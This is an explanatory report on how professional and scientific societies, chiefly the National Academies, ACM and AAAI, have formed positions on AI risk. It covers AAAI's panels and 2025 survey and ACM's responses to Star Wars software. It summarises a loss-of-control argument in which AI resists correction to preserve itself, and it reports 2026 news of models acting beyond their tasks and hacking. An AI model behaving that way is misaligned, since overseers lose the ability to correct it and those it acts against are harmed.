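# How professional and scientific societies have shaped agreement on AI risk

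## How scientific and professional societies reach a position

A scientific or professional society is an organization, independent of any one employer, that scientists or practitioners join or are elected to. Some mainly run journals and conferences, while others also tell governments and the public what doctors, chemists or engineers think about a hazard. Academies are societies that elect their members for distinction, and many consider advising the government one of their duties. The US National Academy of Sciences has had that job since Congress chartered it in 1863. Governments now want the same kind of advice about artificial intelligence (AI).

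When experts disagree about how dangerous a technology may be, no single researcher can speak for the profession, because an equally eminent colleague may hold the opposite view. A society can try to, under its own rules. Societies differ considerably in who drafts a position, who may object, how long the work takes and which questions never reach a draft. Readers who don't know a society's rules can easily misread its alarm, and even more easily its silence.

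### Three things called consensus

People use the word "consensus" for three different things. The first is expert agreement, the share of qualified people who hold a view, whether or not any organization has declared it. Expert surveys measure this. The second is a position statement, which a society adopts by its own rules and issues in its own name. It may rest on a narrow majority of delegates or on the signatures of a few officers. The third is a scientific assessment, a review of the whole literature on a question, like those the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change writes. An assessment can conclude that the evidence is too thin to settle the question, even when most experts hold a firm opinion.

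The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) used to run conferences on disputed medical questions in which the literature review was clearly separate from the panel's statement, and neither was a poll of doctors. According to the NIH Consensus Development Program's *About the Consensus Development Program*, a panel typically heard about 21 speakers. Three presented a systematic review of the literature, and the other 18 were experts on the topic, some with strong opinions. The panel then wrote its own statement and released a draft late on the third and last day.

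The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, three US academies that share one advisory operation, publish consensus studies, which are reports by appointed committees that must agree on the text. The front matter of the National Academies' *Optimizing the Process for Establishing the Dietary Guidelines for Americans* (2017) describes such a report as both the evidence-based consensus of its committee and the position of the National Academies on the question. A small group's agreement, based on a review of the evidence, therefore becomes the institution's official view without a vote by the thousands of people elected to the academies.

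### A committee that has to agree

The fullest account of how a consensus study works is the Academies' 2005 handbook for committee members, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reprinted in *NRC Report Development Procedures* (2016). The National Research Council (NRC) was the Academies' operating arm. A study usually starts with a request from a sponsor, which may be a federal agency, Congress or a foundation. Staff and the sponsor agree on a "statement of task", the exact questions the committee will answer, and an executive committee of the governing board has to approve it. The board often changes the task and occasionally turns a study down.

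Staff then collect names for a committee of roughly 10 to 20 unpaid experts. Sponsors can suggest people but cannot pick them. The president of the National Academy of Sciences approves a provisional list, and the public can comment on it. Every member fills in a form listing financial and professional connections and past public statements, which the committee discusses privately at its first meeting. The handbook distinguishes a point of view from a conflict of interest, which is ordinarily a financial interest that the committee's work could directly affect. A member with a conflict must normally leave, unless the Academies judge the conflict unavoidable and disclose it. Members are expected to have points of view, and if these lean too far one way, the Academies usually add members.

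The committee gathers evidence in open meetings and deliberates in closed ones. The Academy fought for that privacy in the 1990s. It argued that open deliberation could stifle debate and make experts harder to recruit, according to *Federal Research*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Most committees agree unanimously, though any member may publish a dissent. The handbook also warns committees against reaching unanimity by limiting their conclusions so much that they add nothing.

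Outside experts, whose names the committee doesn't know, then review the draft. The committee answers every comment but doesn't have to accept it, and one or two monitors judge whether the answers are adequate. The National Academies ask reviewers to consider whether the evidence and arguments are sound, not whether they personally agree. All the authors must approve the revised text before the sponsor sees it, and the sponsor cannot ask for changes.

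According to the handbook, all this takes six months to two years, not counting the time needed to commission the study. Peter Blair, an Academies executive speaking for himself, told a House committee in *Effective Science and Technology Advice for Congress* (2019) that a study mandated by Congress typically requires both chambers to pass an act and the president to sign it, and that negotiating terms with the agency that pays can add further delay. For example, the 2021 defence authorization act called for a study of AI and the workforce, which the National Academies took on. The report, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, came out in November 2024, nearly four years after the act became law and about two years after ChatGPT appeared.

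The National Academies also have faster formats, such as the "rapid expert consultations" they offer sponsors on urgent, narrow questions. They tell sponsors that these contain no consensus findings, conclusions or recommendations. The consultations therefore provide expertise quickly but are less useful for learning what a profession thinks.

The procedure is meant to keep out members with conflicts of interest, but it has not always done so. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO 2021), a watchdog, examined a 14-member committee that had reported on alleged overcharging by drug makers, and counted two members with disclosed conflicts and seven more with undisclosed ties. By then the Academies had already begun printing members' conflicts in the reports themselves instead of disclosing them only online, according to The Scientist's *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy*.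 The check is awkward to apply to AI, because many of the people who know the largest models best work for the companies that build them. Excluding them deprives a committee of knowledge it may not find elsewhere. The exception for unavoidable conflicts presumably exists for such cases.

Blair thought the need for consensus narrows the range of perspectives on a committee, partly because people with conflicts of interest are absent and partly because a committee can only reconcile deep ideological differences up to a point. He compared the Academies with the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency of Congress that closed in 1995. Its staff described policy options and their consequences without recommending any, so its advisers never had to agree on one. For peer review, he gave the Academies 5 out of 5 and the Office 4. For covering all perspectives, he gave the Academies 3 and the Office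 5.

Some questions never get a committee. Under the National Academies' *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work*, the Academies will not take on work "for which an evidence base is insufficient", and they avoid projects that would require value judgments or look like advocacy. On a strict reading, that would exclude any study of whether AI could kill everyone, since nobody has ordinary data about it. Other Academies documents are looser. The 2005 handbook says studies of risk are among the hardest the Academies do, but that they can be done. Where data are incomplete, a committee uses its reasoned judgment and marks clearly which conclusions rest on judgment and which on evidence. The current review guidelines also allow conclusions that rest mainly on value judgments or on the committee's collective opinion, so long as the report admits this and gives reasons. So the rules probably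 permit a study of the more speculative dangers, if a sponsor wants one and the governing board accepts the question. It is hard to tell from the rules alone how willing the board would be.

### A vote of delegates

The American Medical Association (AMA) makes policy more or less as a legislature does. Its House of Delegates meets twice a year and represents state medical associations, specialty societies, federal services and other groups, more than 170 in all according to the medical news site MDedge. Each group's number of delegates depends on how many of its members also belong to the AMA.

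Most AMA policies begin as a resolution from an individual or a society. Any AMA member can comment on it at an open hearing run by a small group called a reference committee. The committee then recommends adopting the resolution, adopting it with amendments, referring it for further study or for a decision by the trustees, or rejecting it (Berg, 2023, *Doctors' passion to reshape medicine is how AMA policy gets made*). The full House of Delegates takes up these recommendations over the next three days, and any delegate who objects to one can force a debate and a vote (MDedge).

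One doctor with a good case can get a resolution adopted this way. Berg's examples include Tom James, who had worried for years about older patients taking five or more drugs at once. Someone invited him to submit ideas for resolutions, and the House adopted his with only small changes.

If all goes well, a resolution becomes policy at the next meeting, within months, but a referral takes longer. In November 2022 the AMA's House of Delegates sent back a trustees' report on employed physicians, and the trustees' new version reached delegates a year later (AMA, 2023).

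The AMA's House of Delegates does not commission a literature review for each resolution, and outside experts don't have to approve the text. Evidence comes from people who bring it to the hearing, or from the councils and trustees when the House refers an item to them. Anything that cannot win a majority of delegates is filtered out, and probably also anything nobody has time for. The Michigan State Medical Society's *AMA HOD Interim Meeting Wrap-up* reports nearly 200 items of business at a single meeting. With that many items, a recommendation that no delegate challenges can pass with little discussion. The resulting positions are a fair guide to what organised medicine will support, but a weaker guide to what doctors in general believe, since physicians outside the AMA have no part in the process.

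The House can also vote on whether to take a position at all. The agenda for that 2023 meeting included a resolution for the AMA to reconsider its position on medical aid in dying, followed by one for it to become neutral on the subject.

### A policy committee that speaks for a society

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest scientific society in computing, leaves most of its US public policy work to a committee. Under ACM's *US Technology Policy Committee Operating Procedures* (2025), a subcommittee for a policy area drafts a statement, a brief or a reply to a government consultation. The whole committee, which the ACM says has more than 170 members, reviews the draft and comments on it. An executive committee and ACM's management give final approval. The executive committee has five regular members, and several ACM officers, including the chief executive, sit on it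 ex officio.

This is by far the quickest of the three procedures, at least on paper. The rules set no minimum period and don't require a meeting or an outside review, so a text can be ready about as fast as volunteers can write it. That speed matters when a government agency gives the public a few weeks to respond to a proposal.

The drawback is that ACM's ordinary members never vote on a policy statement, and most may never see it. A press release carried in Datanami's *Policy Arm of ACM Calls on Congress* says the statements represent the views of the committee, so newspapers that report one as "computer scientists say" are claiming more than ACM did. Dissent is also hard to see from outside because the operating procedures don't provide for publishing a minority view. A subcommittee's draft can't proceed if a handful of officers and managers won't sign it, whatever their reason.

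ACM committees have used this route for AI. According to Clarkson University, ACM's US and European policy committees set out nine principles for fair and accurate algorithmic systems in a joint statement with two lead authors.

These three routes aren't the only ones. Scientists can also hold an invited conference, as biologists did at Asilomar in 1975 over recombinant DNA.

### A society that may not take a position

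Some societies have ruled out taking positions. The American Economic Association, the main body of US economists, promises in its by-laws to stay out of partisan disputes and not to commit its members to a position on "practical economic questions". The clause also appears in its 1923 certificate of incorporation.

The American Economic Association was far from neutral at first. Richard Ely, who founded it in 1885, wanted it to push for reform, and his draft platform called laissez-faire "unsafe in politics and unsound in morals". The founding meeting cut that phrase but put a milder statement of principles into the first constitution. According to HET Website's *American Economic Association*, a history of the association, some leading economists of the older school refused to join what they saw as a socialist organisation. The association had dropped the statement by the end of 1888. Neutrality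 helped make it a society that economists of all schools could join.

The American Economic Association has sometimes found it uncomfortable to keep its rule against taking sides. *A Brief History of the American Economic Association* (Bernstein, 2008) describes how, during the Second World War, the association's leaders looked for ways to bring members' informed opinion into policy without breaking that rule. They decided that any committee speaking on a controversial question would have to include every academically respectable view. The association's refusal to take a position on the Vietnam War divided its members. It does sometimes speak out against governments that restrict free speech and research. In 2020 its executive committee, under Janet Yellen, condemned police killings of Black people and violent racism. AEI's *The American Economic Association Turns Toward Wokeness* (2020)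 asked why a professional body should take official positions on such topics.

The case for the rule is decent. A society that never commits its members to a position can't pressure those who disagree, and its journals and meetings stay open to all sides. The drawback is that outsiders learn nothing from its silence, since the association would take no position even if economists agreed almost unanimously about some danger. Those who want to speak have to do it as individuals, as the signers of the July 2026 statement on AI and the economy did. They included sixteen Nobel laureates, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

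### The risks at issue

"AI risk" covers several dangers, and a society that has addressed one may not have addressed the others. The dangers include job loss, as well as bias and error, which means systems giving wrong or unfair results in areas such as hiring or lending. Misuse means people using AI to cause harm, such as by breaking into computers or designing a pathogen. Loss of control means AI systems acting against human intentions in ways that people can no longer correct. Extinction risk is the possibility that AI leads to the death of all humans.

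These procedures partly explain why societies have treated AI risks so unequally. Bias and error show up in systems already in use, so a committee has cases to work from. Statistics on jobs exist, and Congress asked about jobs. Misuse in biology or computer security falls under hazards that agencies already manage and will pay to have studied. Researchers can look for early signs of loss of control in today's models, but the outcome that worries people most hasn't happened, and estimates of extinction risk rely heavily on judgment. Committees find it hardest to agree under those conditions, and the Academies' current principles give the governing board its easiest grounds for turning down a study.

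The Academies' own account of their AI work fits that pattern. *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (Kearney, 2026), a summary from September 2026, describes work on the responsible use of AI in research, on jobs, on biotechnology and on cybersecurity. It includes no study of loss of control or extinction.

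## The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 2009 to 2026

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is the main scientific society for AI researchers. It was founded in 1979, publishes a magazine and conference proceedings, and drew about 10,000 people to its 2026 meeting in Singapore, according to *Collaborative AI Conversations* (2026), Association Adviser's interview with AAAI's executive director, Meredith Ellison. It is the society best placed to tell the public what AI researchers think about losing control of AI. Its leading members have taken up the long-term future of AI three times since 2008, twice in panels and once in a letter. Each time, the writers spoke for themselves rather than for AAAI, which journalists and policy writers have often missed.

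### The panel that met at Asilomar

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, was AAAI's president from 2007 to 2009. In 2008 he commissioned the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University, who later became AAAI president. AAAI lists 25 members on its page about the panel, among them Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and the philosopher Margaret Boden.

Under its terms of reference, the panel was to review and answer concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences". It was also to consider the statistician I. J. Good's idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design more intelligent machines, which design better ones still, until people fall far behind. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had called a similar turning point the "singularity".

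David McAllester chaired a subgroup on the pace and control of AI, and David Waltz chaired one on ethical and legal questions. Milind Tambe's subgroup was titled "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing" on AAAI's page, but the corresponding group in the chairs' report deals with "shorter-term challenges", so the emphasis apparently moved toward the near future during the work.

After several months of email and phone calls, the panel met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, on the California coast. Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the site was chosen because it is a fabulous place to sit and reflect, and because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA. The chairs wanted to produce something as crisp and readable as the biologists' report.

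The chairs were careful to limit the comparison with the biologists' meeting. The biologists had met during a moratorium on their own research, while a new technique was advancing quickly. AI had made what the chairs called relatively graceful progress, and AI scientists openly admitted that they found its pace disappointing. Some panelists thought the urgency came mostly from non-experts, and the chairs mentioned a book and a forthcoming film about the singularity.

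The panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control. It still wanted more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, to reduce surprises. Some panelists asked for a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and its variants, since nobody can estimate the likelihood of something so vague. The subgroup on control proposed telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

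In their report, Horvitz and Selman give no argument for the low likelihood beyond the field's slow progress, and they don't say how many panelists shared the view or how strongly. Readers in 2009 learned that eminent people weren't worried, but had little way to check whether they were right.

The warnings about nearer dangers have held up much better. The panel imagined malware that could learn about individuals and organisations over a long period and then secretly act against them. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such case in 2009. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that hackers had used its AI against about 30 companies and government agencies (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate*). The company thought a Chinese state-sponsored group was very likely responsible. Waltz's subgroup raised three issues that are still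 debated: liability for the unforeseen acts of autonomous systems, AI advice on targeting weapons, and machines that show emotions they don't have.

Horvitz and Selman called their text an interim report and wrote that the final one had not yet come out. AAAI's page on the panel, in a copy from June 2026, still linked only to the chairs' report, the slides from a 2009 briefing and a *New York Times* article, so there was probably never a final report. The interim report records no vote by the panel or by AAAI's members, so it is best read as the two chairs' summary of what an invited group thought.

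The 2008–2009 panel had a successor outside AAAI. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces the study of the same name, a long-running review based at Stanford University, back to the panel. A new edition of the study, on how AI has entered the mainstream, appeared in November 2026.

AAAI also kept publishing work by researchers who took the long-term risks more seriously. Its magazine printed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), which called for research on gaining the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls. Its online library now holds *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who want governments to halt dangerous advances toward superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at essentially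 all intellectual tasks. Publishing these papers does not mean AAAI agrees with them, since it publishes thousands of papers and endorses the contents of very few.

### The presidents' letter of 2023

In March 2023 thousands of people began signing the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That spring, AAAI's president-elect and 18 of its current and past presidents, going back to Ed Feigenbaum, president in 1980 and 1981, wrote their own letter. According to AAAI's copy, they wanted to offer "a balanced perspective" on managing progress in the field.

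Much of the letter is about benefits in areas such as cancer screening, weather forecasting and protein structure. One sentence covers the concerns that AI systems may make errors, give biased recommendations, threaten privacy, give bad actors new tools and affect jobs. The presidents did not mention loss of control, superintelligence or extinction. They came closest when they asked AAAI and its members to expand their work on safety, including work on the "longer-term effects" of AI.

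The pause letter asked companies to stop some work temporarily, while the presidents asked for more people to take part. They wanted governments to fund academic research on large models, encourage risk assessment, "insightfully regulate applications" and thwart criminal uses. They wanted companies to give university researchers access to their models and share what they knew about safety and fairness. The request seems partly self-interested, since most of the signers were academics asking for resources for academics. It is still reasonable, because outside researchers can't check a model they can't access.

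The presidents' letter neither mentioned a pause nor argued against one, though its timing could make it look like a rebuttal of the pause letter. Selman signed both letters and had also co-chaired the sceptical panel of 2009, which suggests that these researchers don't fit into fixed camps. He may have changed his mind since 2009, or he may have thought that a pause and more academic research go well together.

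The document is an open letter from an unusually distinguished group of signers, and a line at the bottom attributes the views to them and not necessarily to their institutions. A quick reader could still take it for AAAI's position, because the signers gave their AAAI titles and the letter is on AAAI's website.

### Seventeen chapters and a survey

Francesca Rossi of IBM, AAAI's president at the time, organised a much larger exercise, the Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research. She chose 24 experienced researchers, who worked with her from summer 2024 to spring 2025 in monthly calls and one full-day meeting. Fifteen more people contributed to individual chapters. AAAI published the panel's report in March 2025 (AAAI, 2025). Its 17 chapters cover topics from reasoning, hardware and robots to sustainability and geopolitics, and each ends with results from a survey with 475 respondents.

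Seven of the 25 panelists, counting Rossi, had served on the 2008–2009 panel, and eight had signed the presidents' letter.

The process was looser than a National Academies consensus study. One to three chairs led each chapter, and members discussed and contributed to one another's chapters. Rossi's introduction doesn't describe any outside review or any rule that all 25 members had to agree on the text. A note in the front matter attributes the findings to the panel members, not their institutions or companies, but doesn't specify whether the findings represent AAAI's position. AAAI's name is on the cover, and its staff prepared and sent out the survey. Rossi wrote that she wanted the survey to bring in the opinion of the entire AAAI community, but 475 people is a small group to represent it.

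### What the panel's safety chapter argued

Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, led the chapter on ethics and safety, which is very different in tone from 2009. They argued that rapid progress had made the risks more urgent and more interconnected, and that the world lacked the technical and regulatory means to deal with them.

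Conitzer and Russell also tried to explain why AI researchers had said so little about long-term risk. AI had gone through several "winters", periods when funding and respect dried up after researchers promised too much. Researchers learned from this to avoid speculating about the future, and left that to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom. On this account, they kept quiet about long-term risk partly out of a habit of protecting their reputations. If so, their silence is weak evidence that they had looked at the risk and found it small. The explanation is plausible, but Conitzer and Russell gave it as members of the field and offered no data.

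The chapter's argument for loss of control begins with the claim that it is very hard to specify an objective correctly, as King Midas found when he got exactly what he had asked for. Highly capable AI systems will therefore very likely pursue objectives that differ from ours. Because almost any objective gives a system reason to preserve itself and acquire resources, people would be unable to stop it. Conitzer and Russell quoted Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that "we should have to expect the machines to take control."

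The last step is probably the weakest. A system with the wrong objective and a reason to resist correction must still be capable enough to succeed, and the chapter supports this only by assuming machines more capable than people. It also gives no indication of how likely the outcome is.

Conitzer and Russell responded to the objection that companies stress extreme outcomes to make their work look important and to distract from harms they already cause. They wondered whether companies gain from a story in which their product ends humanity, but they agreed that immediate harms deserve attention and that talk of inevitability can discourage any response. They thought the split between "ethics" and "safety" researchers was artificial. Both groups had opposed autonomous weapons, for example, and about 700 people had attended the first conference of a new association for safe and ethical AI in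 February 2025.

The rest of the chapter covers current harms and open problems. Scammers use AI to change their faces during video calls. Researchers showed that a system built to avoid toxic molecules will design them if someone flips a sign in its objective. The chapter describes methods for making models behave as intended as "extremely brittle". One of its research questions is what might serve as early warning signs that AI systems are escaping human control.

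The survey results in the same chapter show more everyday concerns. Asked about the most pressing ethical challenges, 75% of respondents picked misinformation, about 59% privacy and about 49% responsibility. As remedies, about 74% favoured education, 72% technical research and 61% regulation. About 56% thought that researchers working on short-term and long-term concerns should coordinate more. Loss of control isn't among the top concerns the chapter reports, but the chapter doesn't print the full list of options, so it may have ranked low or may not have been on offer.

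Only about a third of the 475 respondents seem to have answered these questions. Respondents chose which topics to answer on, and most of the chapter's percentages, such as 58.75% and 49.38%, match whole numbers of people out of 160.

### What the survey found about AGI

The chapter on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, contained the most widely repeated numbers. Its contributors included Yoshua Bengio and Peter Norvig. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel found that systems of the time were poor at long-term planning, could not learn continuously and lacked the kind of structured memory for events that people have. It also found that they had large gaps in reasoning about causes and dealing with the physical world, and that there was no agreed definition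 or test of AGI.

The main answers were these:

| Question put to respondents | Majority answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Will "scaling up current AI approaches" yield AGI? | Unlikely or very unlikely | 76% |
| Should research aimed at AGI halt until people can fully control such systems? | No | 70% |
| Should AGI that private companies develop be under public control? | Yes | 82% |
| Which comes first, an acceptable balance of risk and benefit or the direct pursuit of AGI? | Risk and benefit | 77% |

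The proposed halt sets an extremely high bar of full control and has no end date, so a researcher could reject it and still support a six-month pause, or a halt until a model passes certain tests. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* described the majority as people who either didn't support a halt or thought nobody could enforce one, and someone in the second group might be very worried. The 70% therefore doesn't measure how many respondents thought AGI would be safe. The minority, which could be as large as 30%, is striking for a profession asked about stopping part of its own work.

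The respondents behind the 82% and 77% figures wanted work to continue, but without a race and without leaving the result in private hands. Unfortunately, the survey did not ask about the probability of loss of control or extinction, although other surveys of AI researchers have.

Press coverage focused on the 76% figure. Fortune (2025) carried an AFP story in which a majority of academics in the field appeared to back Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had said that scaling up language models wouldn't produce human-level AI. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* applied the figure to large language models, although respondents had judged current AI approaches in general. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* cited the figure as an AAAI finding in a discussion of whether existential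 risk is real. Within months, writers were treating volunteers' answers as evidence of what scientists believe.

### Do 475 volunteers represent the field?

If the 475 were a random sample of AI researchers, the 76% would be accurate to within about four points, and even 160 people would give a usable figure. The survey's size is therefore a minor problem compared with self-selection, since people decided whether to take part and which topics to answer on. Alan Mackworth warns about this in his chapter on robots and embodied AI, because only 31% of respondents chose its questions. Rossi's introduction doesn't say how many people received the survey, so nobody can calculate a response rate. The number of respondents was less than a twentieth of the attendance at AAAI's conference the following year.

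About 67% of respondents gave academia as their main affiliation, and 19% gave a corporate research environment. Just over half were in North America, and about a fifth were students. The survey probably underrepresents the people who train the largest models, because most of them work in companies. They see the effects of scaling most closely, but they also have the strongest financial reasons to believe in it.

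The overweighting of academia alone probably didn't produce the result. Suppose that every corporate respondent was outside the 76% and that the academics and others who answered were typical of their groups. By a rough calculation, doubters would still be a majority of the field unless corporate researchers made up nearly half of it.

A bias within academia could have skewed the 76% figure for doubt that scaling alone would reach AGI. In the reasoning chapter, about 62% of those who answered thought that human-level reasoning would need at least 50% symbolic techniques, meaning the explicit rules and logic that AI researchers used before neural networks became dominant. AAAI has long been a home for that tradition, and a survey at a conference devoted to neural networks might well have drawn different respondents. My guess is that most AI academics did doubt in early 2025 that scaling alone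 would reach AGI, but that the share was below 76%. The survey can't establish either point.

### Have events overtaken the answers?

In coverage of the survey, TechFinitive's *Today's large language models may never be good enough* quoted Russell as saying it had become obvious that "the benefits of scaling in the conventional sense had plateaued." The models of late 2026 are far more capable than any the respondents had used, so it was wrong to take his remark to mean that AI progress was about to stall.

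It is harder to tell whether the 76% were right, because the question set no date and the answer depends on what "current AI approaches" covers. If companies reach AGI by combining larger models with new training methods, both sides will be able to claim they were right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, still described whether scaling is sufficient as arguably the central disagreement among forecasters.

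The same review describes a stronger version of the doubters' view, in which current systems can't reach AGI and can't invent the designs that would. The second claim seems to be the one that matters for safety. If today's systems can help researchers find the missing ideas, AGI could arrive soon even if the doubters are right about scaling. The survey didn't ask whether today's systems can do this.

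AI can also be dangerous before it reaches AGI. Veiga reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both said in July 2026 that some of their models had acted on their own, beyond the tasks people had set, and that Anthropic disclosed hacking by three of its models. These incidents may be examples of the early warning signs that Conitzer and Russell had asked about sixteen months earlier, and in that respect the safety chapter has held up better than the widely quoted figure.

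### What AAAI and its officers said in 2026

AAAI followed the report with online panel discussions. According to UMBC's announcement of the first, *The Past, Present and Future of Artificial General Intelligence 6/16* (2025), AAAI promised balanced perspectives on the potential of AGI and the "serious considerations" around it. Holger Hoos, Horvitz and Russell spoke, and Rossi moderated. Smith posted the second discussion on 2 January 2026 (*AAAI presidential panel*, 2026). In it, Rodney Brooks, Thomas Dietterich, Gary Marcus and Peter Stone discussed the gap between AI's public image and what the technology can do. Marcus, a well-known critic of claims about language models, had not been on the panel behind the report. Neither event committed AAAI to anything.

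Ellison's May 2026 interview is the closest thing to an official comment on the report that year. She said the report's timing reflected the fact that AI was again a hot topic in the media, and that it seemed right to show how much research remained. She called the report unfinished and said AAAI planned to add chapters in the coming months. The interviewer didn't ask about loss of control, and she didn't discuss it.

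In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Days earlier, two former safety researchers at his company had complained publicly that existential threats were getting too little attention. On 23 September, Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI addressed the UN Security Council, where Altman said that "we could lose control of the future to AI", according to AP's *AI company leaders warn UN of risk to humanity* (2026).

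Two news searches on 6 December 2026 found no response from AAAI. Copies of its website from June and July predate the alarm, so a statement published only there could have been missed. The menu in the June copy listed the two presidential panels and two old policy reports, but no position statement on the risks of AI.

The gap is a little odd given those old reports. The 1994 report advised ARPA, the US military's research agency, on intelligent systems, and the 1995 report covered the national information infrastructure. AAAI was evidently willing to publish policy advice under its own name when the subject was what AI could do for the government.

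## ACM and IEEE, from missile-defence software to AI agents

Engineers who build computer systems are more likely to belong to ACM or the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which also publishes technical standards, than to AAAI. Long before modern AI, ACM had to decide how to speak about a dangerous computing project, the US government's proposed automated defence against nuclear missiles. Its leaders talked about reliability in general and left individuals to comment on the project itself, and ACM has handled AI in much the same way.

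### The 1984 resolution

By the early 1980s, banks, hospitals and governments relied so heavily on computers that people worried about breakdowns. *The Boundaries of Responsibility* (Kennedy, 2025) describes two 1981 studies, one by the Office of Technology Assessment and one by the OECD, that warned of "societal vulnerability" to computer failures. Since the Vietnam War, some computer scientists had also been pressing ACM to take political positions, especially against military uses of their work.

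ACM's governing Council passed its resolution on 8 October 1984, according to the index in Neumann (1986), *RISKS-1.46*. The Council warned that computer systems can and do fail, and that nobody should take their reliability for granted, especially in air traffic control, medicine or weapons, where a failure could kill people. It also said that developers could reduce the risks to a reasonable level and that the public had a right to insist on this, but it did not ask anyone to stop building such systems.

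Kennedy discusses a public statement that computer scientists released that year, apparently this one, and sees it as an effort both to shore up confidence in computers and to define a professional duty. In Kennedy's account, the scientists rejected calls to take political positions and settled for a narrower idea of responsibility. Reliability was probably the most that members who took Pentagon money and members who opposed it could agree on.

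The Council's long argument about its role also led to a public forum, according to *Reflections on Computer-Related Risks* in Communications of the ACM. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, ran the RISKS Forum as an email digest from 1 August 1985, under ACM's Committee on Computers and Public Policy. Anyone could contribute, though the rules asked people to avoid "overt political statements". The first volume ran to 46 issues in ten months, on subjects including pharmacy systems, bank errors and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In the second issue (Neumann, 1985, *RISKS-1.2*), a reader asked who should take the blame when an AI diagnostic program misleads a doctor.

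### A program nobody could test

In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". This led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which the press called "Star Wars". It was supposed to detect a Soviet missile attack, tell the warheads from the decoys and destroy them. Software would have to run the battle. The Pentagon office in charge, the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), set up a ten-member panel on the computing problems. David Parnas, a professor at the University of Victoria who had advised the US Navy since 1972, resigned from the panel in June 1985. The Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel* called this the first known resignation by a scientist hired by the office.

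Parnas left and explained in eight short essays why he thought nobody could trust the software. American Scientist printed them, and ACM's magazine reprinted them that December as part of the risks forum's work. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) stressed that he had no objection to defence work and had done plenty of it.

His case starts with the difference between software and ordinary analog devices such as amplifiers. The designer of an analog device can use the mathematics of continuous functions. A small change in the input produces a small change in the output, so the device won't behave unexpectedly between the points the designer has tested. A program has no such guarantee, because it has an enormous number of separate states and no repetitive structure, and nobody can test every case.

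Software is usable despite its errors because programmers repair it while it is in use. Parnas wrote that companies release a program when the rate of finding new errors drops to a level managers accept. The Navy flew programmers out to its ships by helicopter to fix code.

Missile defence would have allowed no such repairs. Its designers would not have known beforehand what the enemy's decoys looked like or which of their own computers would survive the first minutes of a war. They could not have tested the system under realistic conditions, and the war would have been too short to find and fix a fault.

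Parnas then considered techniques that might have rescued the project. Better software engineering reduces errors without eliminating them, and it works best when people have built something similar before, which nobody had. Mathematical proof could show only that a program met its specification, and nobody could write a trustworthy specification for this system. Every proof he had seen was also for a program of well under 500 lines.

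He was harsher about AI, and separated two meanings of the term. One was any program that solves a problem people had thought required human intelligence. He admired some of that work but found no special technique in it. The other was the rule-based programming then in fashion, in which researchers ask experts for their rules of thumb and turn them into code. The rules are inconsistent and incomplete, and programmers add another whenever the program meets a case it can't handle. "One never knows when the program will fail," he wrote. He also doubted that any human expert could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight, which would leave no expert for the program to copy.

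Some of this is now out of date. Today's AI models learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, and by 2009 researchers had proved the correctness of an operating-system kernel of several thousand lines. The complaint about systems that people improve by trial and error, without understanding them, has held up better.

The essays conclude that nobody could ever be confident the system would work. This is a weaker claim than saying it would fail, but Parnas thought it was enough to put Reagan's goal out of reach. In *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software*, a paper for an IEEE Computer Society conference, Parnas (1986) argued that a country unable to trust its shield could not give up deterrence. He also made the case to a congressional committee, warning of catastrophic failure, as Gordon (1985) reported in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*.

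Martin Moore, a software analyst at RCA, replied on ACM's forum that the world already relied on systems nobody could fully test. He had written most of the central software for destroying errant missiles at Cape Canaveral. If the software failed to act, thousands of people could die, and if it acted by mistake, it could destroy a space shuttle. He judged the risk acceptably low. But the Cape Canaveral engineers presumably knew the missiles they were dealing with, and no enemy was trying to fool them. Moore's stronger argument was that some system would sooner or later get "life-and-death authority over the entire planet", and that if the best engineers refused the work as impossible, second-rate ones would do it. People at AI companies now defend their work in similar terms.

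The computer scientist Jim Horning spent a day with the panel in August 1985, and his trip report on the same forum probably shows best where the two sides disagreed. He found that the members were neither crazies nor charlatans. They accepted Parnas's view that present techniques could not produce the software then being considered, and that AI, automatic programming and proof together wouldn't solve the problem. But they still thought they might be able to change the problem, for example by designing the rest of the system around the software's needs.

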